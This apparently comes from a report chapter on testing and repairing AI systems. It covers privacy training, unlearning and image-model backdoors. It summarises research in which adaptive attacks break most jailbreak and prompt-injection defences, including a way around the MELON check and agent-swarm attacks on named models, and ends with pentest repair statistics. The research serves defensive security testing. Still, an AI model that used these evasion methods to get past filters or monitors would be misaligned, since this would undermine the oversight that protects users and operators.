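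Differentially private training protects single records too. The program computes a separate gradient for each training record and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed length. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights. This limits how far any one record can move the weights, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect. With an ε of 2, for example, no membership inference attack can identify more than about 0.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

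The noise also hides useful patterns. In 2022, De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, while ordinary training gives about 95%. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights and an ε of at most 2, and described its abilities as similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The insurer could limit the loss by starting with a model trained on public text and using private training only for its customers' letters.

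Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular records from a trained model. Retraining without those records is the reliable method. To reduce the computation required, a developer can divide the data among several smaller models in advance and retrain only the one whose data included the record, but the combined system may be less accurate. Faster methods adjust the existing weights to make the unwanted text less likely, but the text may still be extractable. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that after certain unlearning methods, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. This rose to 83% after quantization, a common way to save memory by storing weights at lower numerical precision. A retest should therefore repeat the extraction attack on every version the company deploys, including compressed ones.

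### Repairing a model with a backdoor

The safest response to a backdoor is to discard the model. If the insurer can trace the dishonest garage's photos, it can return to an older version while it removes the photos and retrains from a clean starting point. Training the backdoored model further on clean photos takes less computation but may leave the backdoor in place.

If the testers have reconstructed the trigger, they can put it on clean photos, keep the correct labels and briefly train the model on them. Neural Cleanse reported that this reduced the success rate of the backdoors it tested to below 7%, with little loss of accuracy. But the reconstruction may differ from the attacker's real sticker, and the model may contain a second backdoor. The retest should use the real sticker, if the insurer can get it, in various sizes and positions.

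An organisation that only rents a model can switch to another, or limit the model's permissions so that a hidden trigger can do little damage.

### Why a fix needs an attack designed to beat it

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Research on images showed why such attacks matter. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, for example with a step that rounds pixel values. An attacker can get around rounding by computing the gradient as if that step did nothing. With methods like this, the team broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

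In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did something similar for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. One automated attack searched with gradients, another trained an attacker model by rewarding it for successes, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising prompts. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

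| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% success against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% success against PIGuard, more than 90% against the others |
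| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% success against MELON |

Tests of MELON, a defence against planted instructions, show how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise the same documents. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction. Attackers who didn't know this succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew it and planted instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising.

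Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one automated search, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would do better.

The study tested whether a determined attacker could succeed, regardless of how much effort it took. Attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, could see each filter's confidence score. A claimant sees no such score, so a filter may still stop most careless fraudsters. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this, but not as the only protection.

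### Newer attacks and a failed optimiser

Later work suggests that the gap varies with the model and the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, against fixed and adaptive attacks. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

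By autumn 2026, the newest models resisted nearly all the attacks that people had devised in public competitions. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompt injection was therefore solved. They had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 queries to the target. An attack succeeded if the target made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request.

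Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, but in only 66 when they had all 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in just one. All 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's failures within 150 queries came when another copy of the model ran the swarm, so testers who used only weaker Gemini models as attackers would have missed them.

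These figures don't measure the risk in a finished product, because the Google DeepMind researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and most of the tool calls they tried to trigger were harmless. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attack succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

An attack program that finds no weaknesses may simply not be working. *RAISED* (2026) describes a new defence whose developers tried an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers did not count this as evidence of robustness. Testers can check for this problem by running the same program on an undefended copy of the system, where it should succeed.

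The insurer's retest should therefore include new letters written to get past the fix, as well as the old one. To write them, the testers need to know exactly what changed and have enough time and queries. If one works, the developers shouldn't just add it to a blocklist and rerun the test, because the defence could then pass by recognising the testers' examples. The testers should keep some attacks secret from the developers until the final retest.

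### How often companies repair what testers find

The best-known figures on repairs come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. It has an interest in showing that AI systems need more testing, although an outside firm analysed its data. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model applications as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall.

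Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) calls this a 2.7-fold increase in the concentration of serious risks. The figure compares the share of flaws that are serious, so an AI application may not have more serious flaws in total. If testers found 12 serious flaws among 100 in a website and 8 among 25 in a chatbot, the shares would be 12% and 32%, although the website had more serious flaws. Customers also choose which applications to test, and may choose the ones that worry them most.

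Companies fixed 38% of the serious AI findings in the 2026 data, up from 21% a year earlier in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). This was still the lowest share for any kind of test, compared with 77% for programming interfaces. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer blames flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain every unfixed finding, since customers can often limit a model's permissions without the provider's help.

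Over the same year, the average time to repair a serious AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) notes that such averages include only the findings that someone fixed. The average can therefore rise when companies start repairing harder findings. Suppose they repaired the easiest 21 of every 100 findings in 19 days on average, as before, and then also repaired 17 harder ones in 57 days on average. The overall average would be 36 days, although no repair had become slower.

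Cobalt prefers this explanation, and it may well be right. But the data cover several years, so some of the new repairs may be late repairs of old findings, which would raise both the repair rate and the average time. The figures are also hard to interpret because Cobalt called the 19 days a mean in 2025 and a median in 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) calls both figures means. The calculation above works only for means. It would be more informative to follow all the findings from one year and report how many were still open after 30, 90 and 365 days.

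The mix of findings seems to have changed even more. In 2024, SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests, at 19.4%, while prompt injection made up about 11.5%. In the 2026 data, prompt injection was the most common, at 37.6%. Developers may have fixed more of their ordinary database flaws, or testers may have become better at attacking models. Part of the change could also come from how testers label findings. If a hostile prompt makes an assistant send a harmful command to a database, one tester may record SQL injection and another prompt injection. The 2026 list also includes only categories specific to language models, so it doesn't show how common SQL injection still is.
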